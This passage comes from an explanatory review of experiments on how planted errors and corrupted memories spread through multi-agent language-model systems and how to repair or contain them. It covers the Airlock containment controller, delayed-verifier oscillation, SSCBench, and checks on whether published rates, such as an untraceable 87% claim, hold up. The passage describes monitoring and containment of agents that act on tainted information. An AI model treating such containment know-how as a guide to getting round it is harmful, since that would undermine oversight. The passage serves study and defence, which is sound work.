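Repairing too little thus leaves wrong answers, while repairing too much mainly wastes work, as long as the system replaces the conclusions it withdraws. When the software withdrew every dependent conclusion without having the model answer again, wrong answers rose to 0.71 per episode, which is worse than with no repair. Later steps can use a correct conclusion, and deleting it forces the model to guess.

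The savings depend on the task. On public questions that require looking up one fact after another, 94% to 100% of the dependent intermediate answers did change, so little repair work could be skipped. Using a separate language model to choose the links also took far more tokens than it saved. DeepSeek-flash used about 100,000 tokens per episode to label the links and saved only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of repair work. The experiments concern one agent's memory, and a program supplies each correction at a known step. In a team, another agent might have copied the conclusion into a record with no link to the source. *MemTX* (2026), a design for repairing memory through such links, has the same limit because it never repairs a derived record whose source nobody recorded.

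### Failures that return after a repair

A system can answer correctly immediately after a repair while its store still contains faulty memories. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, injected faulty memories into 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks, let each task fail, and then identified the faulty memories for the repair method. To test whether a repair lasted, they loaded the repaired store into a fresh system and repeated the user's last request.

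| Repair | Tasks recovered | Correct memories kept | Recovered tasks that failed again | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 78.9% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Empty the whole store | 40.7% | 0% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Repeat only the affected steps that bear on the answer | 85.3% | 100% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Repeat nearly every step | 84.0% | 100% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

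The last two methods look equally good until the second request, when repeating nearly every step does clearly better than the targeted method but uses about four times as many model calls. Most of the failures that returned with the targeted method were due to stale facts, and 78.1% of the recovered tasks in that category failed again.

The targeted method keeps a derived memory if at least one of its sources is outside the affected records. This preserved 141 of the 143 derived memories it examined. The check is lenient, because one sound source may support only part of a conclusion. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* adapted the check to its episodes, where most conclusions combine several facts. The adapted check kept every conclusion and repaired none. The supplier's cost figure might also pass such a check, because the analyst presumably took the price from a correct row.

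### A fault already spreading when the alarm comes

Zhan and colleagues built Airlock to stop a fault, once detected, from causing further actions outside the store, such as commands to devices. The system sits between the agents and the devices they control and logs what each agent receives. When an alarm identifies a faulty item, Airlock applies the taint rule to find the work that has used it, then pauses agents or blocks their commands.

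In the smart-home test with the corrupted schedule, a planner supplies the schedule. The assistant reads it, answers users' questions and switches a lamp. A separate automation agent controls two other devices and never reads the schedule. The experimenters triggered the alarm either before the assistant read the schedule or 15 seconds after it began serving users.

In a typical run without intervention, 15 of the 81 tasks were tainted by the time of the late alarm. The assistant had already carried out 7 tainted lamp commands, but 13 more were still preventable, the first of them 7.6 seconds away. The next table compares responses, with averages over five runs:

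| Response | Tainted lamp commands after the alarm, early / late | Correct answers, early / late | Automation commands, early / late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 0 / 13 | 45 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Stop the whole team around the fault | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block every device command | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Airlock, pausing all tainted tasks | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
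| Airlock, blocking only tainted commands | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |

Blocking the source was fully effective when the alarm came early but prevented nothing when it came late, because by then the assistant had the schedule in its memory and could use it without the original.

Airlock averaged 9 correct answers across the five early runs because one run produced 45 and the other four produced none. In the successful run, the block arrived before the assistant read the schedule. In the others, it arrived too late. After a late alarm, no response produced a correct answer, because Airlock stops actions but doesn't repair memory. Its second setting let the assistant keep talking to users, but nearly all of the assistant's answers were tainted. The experimenters had decided in advance that only device commands needed protection. If wrong answers count as harm, that setting did little to reduce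 it.

### Harm prevented and healthy work lost

Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven workflows, each with seven agents. At the median late alarm, a fault had tainted five tasks, or 48% of its eventual reach, and two harmful actions per run were still preventable. Across all the workflows, only 1 of 76 preventable actions was already in a queue, so emptying the queue would have missed the other 75, which came from tasks that had not yet run.

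| Response | Runs with no tainted action after the alarm | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty agent's output | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's future links | 12 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Stop every task downstream in the plan | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, pausing all tainted tasks | 54 of 54 | 83% |
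| Airlock, blocking selected actions | 54 of 54 | 100% |

Stopping the source preserved healthy work but usually came too late to prevent harm, while the broad measures prevented harm but lost much of the healthy work. In a further comparison, cancelling every task with the controls of A2A, Google's framework for connecting agents, prevented all tainted actions but kept none of the healthy work. Returning a run to an earlier checkpoint in LangGraph, another framework, also prevented the tainted actions, but it kept only 16% of the work without repeating it and repeated 25 external actions. If one of those had been an order to a supplier, the rollback would have placed a duplicate order.

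The medians overstate the difference between Airlock's two settings, selective blocking and pausing every tainted task. Over 48 matched runs, selective blocking kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work, which is within chance variation. It had a clear advantage only when tainted agents kept starting new tasks and taking undeclared actions. In that case, it kept all the healthy work, while pausing every tainted task kept 54%.

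These results were obtained under favourable conditions. Simple programs carried out the workflow plans, so no agent could notice the mistake on its own. The alarm also identified the true origin of the fault. When Zhan and colleagues had the alarm identify only a downstream symptom, Airlock ranked the true origin second in all 36 runs. In one workflow, the fault had also spread along a sibling branch, and containment that started from the symptom failed in all nine runs. With 63 agents, the logs reached the controller so late that only 1 of 22 runs stayed free of tainted actions after the alarm.

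A smaller test with language models supports the main result. The agents prepared meeting rooms from a calendar with one corrupted booking, and the model that read the booking accepted it in every run. Airlock prevented all wrong actions after the alarm. When the error reached the team through its main planner, pausing all tainted tasks left all six user questions unanswered. Selective blocking let the assistant answer five of the six correctly, since only one was about the room with the corrupted booking.

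Because taint records exposure, it can also hinder repair. In a document-editing trial, Airlock marked 11 of 22 entries on the agents' shared board as tainted because of three stale passages. It also reopened the incident whenever an agent read a tainted text to fix it.

### When a late correction makes things worse

A late correction may do more than miss its chance. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models a group whose verifier responds to an error that is several rounds old. If the agents already agree with one another and nothing else pushes them away from the truth, the model reduces to this:

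`next error = current error − strength × error d rounds ago`

Suppose the group starts with an error of 1 and the verifier's information is two rounds old:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| Strength 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At strength 1, the group reaches the truth after one round, but the verifier goes on correcting the old error. The belief overshoots, the verifier reacts to the overshoot two rounds late, and the swings grow. At strength 0.3, the belief overshoots slightly and then settles. The swings die out only if the strength is below this ceiling:

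`ceiling = 2 × sin(π / (4d + 2))`

The upper limit on correction strength is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two and 0.285 for five, so a slower verifier has to make weaker corrections. Itkin's full model adds the influence of neighbouring agents and a constant push from faulty ones.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that a belief is a single number, influence between agents is mutual, the verifier is always right, and the correction is proportional to the old error. The last assumption fits a group that nudges an estimate up or down, but not a checker who overwrites "21" with "12", because repeating that correction leaves the row at 12.

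Evidence from language models is limited. Itkin had agents from six models estimate numbers and told them to follow a correction computed by a program. When the correction had a strength of 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, the estimates swung past the truth in both directions in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Without a delay, they did so in at most 4% of runs. The experiment shows that agents can pass on swings produced by an external rule, but not that ordinary fact-checking follows such a rule. A later study of 400 factual questions used a language model to do the checking. Its results did not show whether delay made errors fluctuate more or less, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

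The model still gives a practical reason to measure every round after a correction. In the strength 1 example, a researcher who looked only at round 1 would conclude that the correction had worked.

### A procedure for the supplier run

The experimenter can make the correction instead of waiting for the checker, which allows a comparison of different moments:

| Correct the row | What exists by then | What the run tests |
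|---|---|---|
| At step 5 | The researcher has read the row | Whether an early correction leaves any error behind |
| At step 8 | The cost figure and the draft are wrong | Whether the team repairs them before it delivers the report |
| Just after step 12 | The customer has the wrong report | Whether the team withdraws or replaces it |

For each moment, the experiment then runs as follows:

1. Save the team's state just before the correction. Continue from it several times with the correction and several times without.
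2. Decide whether to tell the agents. A silent edit tests whether they reread the row, and a notice tests whether they act on the news. The two should be separate conditions, since a broadcast to every agent worked far better in the false-belief experiments than an article that agents had to find.
3. Observe the same number of steps after each correction, even if this means extending the run. Otherwise a late correction has less time to take effect.
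4. At every step, compare the row, the cost figure and the draft with their correct values.
5. Give the final store to a fresh team with a new question about the supplier, to see whether the error returns.

The results should report two costs together: the harm that remains after the correction and the healthy work lost in preventing it. For a correction at step 8, three possible responses would compare like this:

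| Response | Wrong outputs delivered | Correct outputs lost | Records redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only the row | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the row and stop the team | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct the row and redo the cost figure and draft | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If a test counts only wrong outputs, stopping the team scores as well as repairing its work, even though a stopped team would deliver neither the report nor the schedule to the customer.

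## Checking whether a reported result can be relied on

A carefully counted result can still be unreliable. The agents may have had no way to notice the planted error, for example, or the test software may have caused the effect that the experimenters attribute to the error. Readers can check for most of these problems using the published report.

### Could the agents have known better?

An agent that adopts a planted record can be said to have ignored the truth only if the truth was in its input before it used the record. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the truth was there in time, using single agents that serve customers of a simulated shop and airline.

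In one of the four faults that He and colleagues studied, an agent asks the airline's software to change a booking. The software reports success but leaves the booking as it was. An agent that looks up the booking again sees the old flight. The researchers recorded when this evidence reached the agent and when the agent first used the false report, for example by telling the customer about the new flight.

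They admitted a case only if they had found a permitted sequence of steps that revealed the truth before the first use, which excludes faults that no agent could have caught. A model also had to solve each task without the fault before it faced the faulted version. The study has 120 cases, 30 for each fault, and 1,191 faulted runs with five models. For the booking fault, the first run of each case with each model gave these results:

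| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Runs in which it adopted the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents adopted the false report in 101 of 141 runs (72%), but in 84 of those runs they did not check in time. The rate at which agents rely on the report despite contrary evidence should be calculated only from the 57 runs in which that evidence came first. They did so in 17 of the 57, or 30%.

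Deepseek-v4-pro and gpt-5.6-terra adopted the report in every run. But deepseek-v4-pro never saw the contrary evidence in its 30 runs, and gpt-5.6-terra saw it in time in only 2 of 25, so we can learn almost nothing from their 100% adoption rates about how they treat such evidence. Gpt-5.6-luna saw the evidence first in all 29 of its runs and adopted the report once. The agents chose whether to look, and models that check more often may also judge better, so the table isn't proof that seeing the evidence lowers adoption.

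An agent can also overlook evidence it has. Another fault moved the return date of a round trip to before the outbound flight. The agents adopted the impossible date in all 149 runs, even though the same response from the software showed both dates.

In the supplier run, neither the analyst nor the writer opened the supplier's offer. The run therefore shows that they failed to check the delivery time, but not that they saw the correct time and ignored it. If only the checker had access to the offer, it would be unfair to fault them even for failing to check.

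He and colleagues also distinguish between preventing an error, later ceasing to believe it, and repairing its effects. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged booking too late, 26 no longer endorsed the false report at the end, but that does not undo anything they did in the meantime.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs in which nobody had planted an error. A language model read each run and traced the failure to its earliest cause. The researchers had no second set of human annotations to measure the model's reliability, but in 59% of the 88 runs that allowed a comparison, the model placed the origin within one step of the mistake that earlier human annotators had called decisive.

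| | Natural failures | Supplier run |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of error | Wrong decision in 42% of runs, invented fact or result in 26%, misread or dropped observation in 11% | Wrong fact |
| Where it began | An agent's plan, evidence or beliefs in 71 runs, messages or other shared state in 11 | Shared table |
| When it began | After 18% of the run (median) | After 21% of the run |
| Recorded hops from origin to symptom | 5 (median) | 3 on the longest path |
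| Second, independent error that also reached the failure | In 34 runs | None |

A hop occurs each time an agent reuses the wrong information. The longest path in the supplier run goes from the row to the cost figure, then to the draft and then to the report. Natural errors also moved between parts of the system, such as an agent's own knowledge, messages to colleagues and outside files. In 10 runs they stayed within one part, in 42 they spanned two, and in 43 they spanned three or more.

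The supplier experiment matches the natural failures well in its timing, and its false delivery time resembles an invented fact. Its starting point, shared state, is less typical. Of the 11 natural errors that began there, 10 began when a manager agent gave its group a garbled or substituted task. A wrong entry in shared state more often appears partway through a failure, after one agent has formed a wrong belief and passed it on.

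That difference could make planted errors easier to correct. An agent that writes a mistake into a table itself still has the reasoning behind it in its input, and may repeat or defend the mistake. In the supplier run, no agent has a reason to defend "21 days" at the start. An experimenter can get closer to the natural case by giving the researcher agent a false copy of the offer and letting it write the wrong row itself. The Correlated Promotion Benchmark also introduces errors through source documents.

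Injecting a false fact also can't reproduce the largest group of natural errors, in which an agent had adequate information but made a bad decision. Injecting a fault into a plan comes closer to reproducing them.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. This fits the booking experiments, in which agents overlooked an impossible date. These counts don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the study includes only failures and leaves out runs in which an agent used the evidence and saved the task.

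### Did the apparatus produce the effect?

The same study found a fault in the test software. In 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The published labels for 21 of those 25 runs attributed the failure to an agent other than the coordinator.

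An experimenter can also build the effect into a simulation. Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, wanted to know whether agents that communicate amplify one another's biases. The measure starts with how far each agent's distribution of answers departs from an even spread over the possible categories. It then compares a test condition with a baseline of isolated agents:

`amplification = mean departure in the test condition / mean departure in the baseline`

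A value above 1 looks like amplification. In a simulation with 30 repetitions per condition, communicating agents averaged 0.84 when they worked with text and 1.40 when they worked with images, so images seemed to make bias spread.

The simulator treated images and text differently in only one module, which added noise and a shift to the answers of agents working with images. Liu switched this module off and repeated the runs with the same random seeds:

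| Simulated agents | Module on | Module off |
|---|---|---|
| Images, communicating | 1.40 | 0.87 |
| Images, isolated | 1.48 to 1.55 | 0.95 to 1.03 |
| Text, communicating | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The isolated agents could not influence one another, but their values were at least as high as those of the communicating agents until the module was turned off, so the module had produced the apparent amplification directly.

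Liu later obtained a value of 1.72 with real images and GPT-4o-mini, compared with 1.02 for text, and takes this as support for the simulation's prediction. But the baseline was again isolated agents working with text. No test with real models included isolated agents looking at images, so the images may simply have changed each agent's answers, as the module did in the simulation.

In the supplier experiment, a control edit would show whether editing itself has an effect. Running each agent alone with the wrong row in its input would show how many errors occur without communication.

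### Is the sample large enough?

Suppose a store lets through none of 200 injected errors. The true rate of contamination may still be above zero, because a rare event can fail to occur in 200 attempts. For zero events in n independent attempts, a common method, the Wilson interval, gives this upper limit:

`upper limit = z² / (n + z²)`

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, seeing no contamination in 200 attempts gives an upper limit of 3.84 / 203.84, or about 1.9%. If the true rate were 1.9%, an experimenter would see no contamination in about 2% of tests of this size. At that rate, a store that received 10,000 similar errors would let through about 190.

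| Attempts without an event | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 200 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

The quicker formula 3/n gives 1.5% for 200 attempts because it is a one-sided limit. PatchBoard's zero counts came from samples of 200, but they also follow from its design.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated injections into the same few tasks are not. Suppose the 200 attempts consist of 20 in each of 10 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts in the same task. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5, which leaves the equivalent of 19 independent attempts. The upper limit rises from 1.9% to about 17%.

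He and colleagues allow for related cases by resampling whole groups of them, but this method fails when every result is the same. For one fault in the simulated shop, the evidence eventually reached gpt-5.6-luna in all 18 runs, so the resampled interval for the share of runs without evidence is 0% to 0%. He and colleagues warn that such an interval describes only the cases observed. Even if the 18 runs were independent, the true share could be as high as 18%.

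Small samples can also make an effect appear where there is none. In one of Liu's tests with real models, five repetitions gave an amplification of 3.30. A later test with 15 repetitions and identical instructions for all agents gave 0.998. Liu attributes the earlier value to noise, though the change in instructions may have contributed.

### Can the number be traced to an experiment?

According to a widely repeated claim, one corrupted value in a multi-agent system poisoned 87% of downstream decisions within four hours. Versions of it appear on the websites of two security companies, in Stellar Cyber's *Top Agentic AI Security Threats in Late 2026* and Vectra AI's *Agentic AI security explained*. Others appear in Pan's *The Silent Corruption Problem in Parallel Agent Systems*, in CyborgNinja1's *87% Compromised in 4 Hours* and in an article by Rotalabs, which works on memory for agents.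 They disagree about where the figure came from and what caused the damage:

| Page | Credited source | What started the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar Cyber | Galileo, December 2026 | A compromised agent |
| Vectra AI | Galileo, December 2025 | Memory poisoning |
| Pan | Galileo | A corrupted state value |
| CyborgNinja1 | Obsidian Security | A compromised agent |
| Rotalabs | Galileo, December 2025 | A compromised agent |

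None of the five pages gives a title for the research, the number of agents, the model, the definition of a decision or the result of a control run. CyborgNinja1 adds an hour-by-hour story about a poisoned email, in which the 87% refers to a single agent's later decisions. The Rotalabs page ends with a reading list that includes nothing by Galileo.

A search for the original simulation turned up no report of it. The likeliest origin is a December 2025 post on the website of Galileo, a company that sells monitoring tools for agents. In that post, Wells (2025), in *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail and How to Prevent Cascading Errors*, describes no such simulation but includes three similar details:

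- Failure rates in multi-agent systems range from 41% to 86.7%.
- Coordination takes more than 4 seconds with eight or more agents.
- A single compromised agent can poison an entire workflow.

Someone may have merged these into one result, rounding 86.7% to 87% and turning seconds into hours. This is a guess, but it would explain why nobody describes a method. The failure rates come from a study known as MAST. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that MAST collected more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks and found failure rates of 41% to 87%. These rates don't measure how far a planted error spread.

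The 87% figure is therefore not usable evidence. It is plausible, since the notice planted by Xie and colleagues spread at least as far in their frameworks. But Xie and colleagues describe what they planted, where they put it and how they counted, so a reader can judge what their result means.

### Would the same happen in a deployed system?

Several experiments on shared memory used models with about 8 billion parameters. The false-belief experiments showed that rates vary too much between models to apply one model's rate to another. More capable models are not always more careful. When the airline software falsely reported success, Claude Sonnet 5 saw the contrary evidence in time in only 1 of 27 runs.

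Small details of the software can matter as much as the model. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to look up the booking after changing it, the number of runs with such a check fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and adoption of the false report rose from 76 runs to all 115. A test on a slightly different interface could therefore give badly wrong results for the deployed system.

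Short runs can miss the consequences of an error. In the Magentic-One failures that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines, a median of 18 steps passed between an error's origin and its symptom. The supplier run has only 11 steps after the edit, so it would have ended before at least half of those errors surfaced. In 92 of the 95 runs with natural failures, the agents did not act on any shared or outside system, so the study can't be used to estimate how often an error leads to a wrong payment or order.

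Invented facts are a reasonable substitute for a company's private delivery times, but a poor one for facts that models learned in training. Access to sources also matters, because a deployed agent may be able to open the original document, unlike the consumer in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark.

Simulated agents are even further from a deployed system. The baseline departure from an even spread was about 0.018 in Liu's simulation and 0.31 for DeepSeek-Chat, a 17-fold difference that the amplification ratio does not show. The simulation also predicted that five communicating text agents would become more alike, with a value of 0.88, but two real models gave values close to 1. Before relying on a published rate, a developer should repeat the test on a copy of the deployed system, with the same models, tools and usual run length.

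### What a report should state

A report on a planted-record experiment should let readers make these checks themselves. It should state:

- the exact edit, its place and moment, and the number of runs in which it took effect
- the models, their settings and instructions, and which agents could read the record
- the number of tasks, runs per task and control runs, and how much the control runs differed from one another
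- what the experimenters counted, with the numerator and denominator of every rate
- how many agents had contrary evidence before they used the record, only afterwards or never
- how the experimenters judged adoption, and how often people agreed with an automatic judge
- confidence intervals that allow for repeated runs of the same task
- how long they observed each run, and how many records were still wrong at the end
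- after a correction, the wrong outputs that remained and the correct work that was lost
- every run that crashed or that the experimenters excluded, with the reason
- where readers can find the logs and the code
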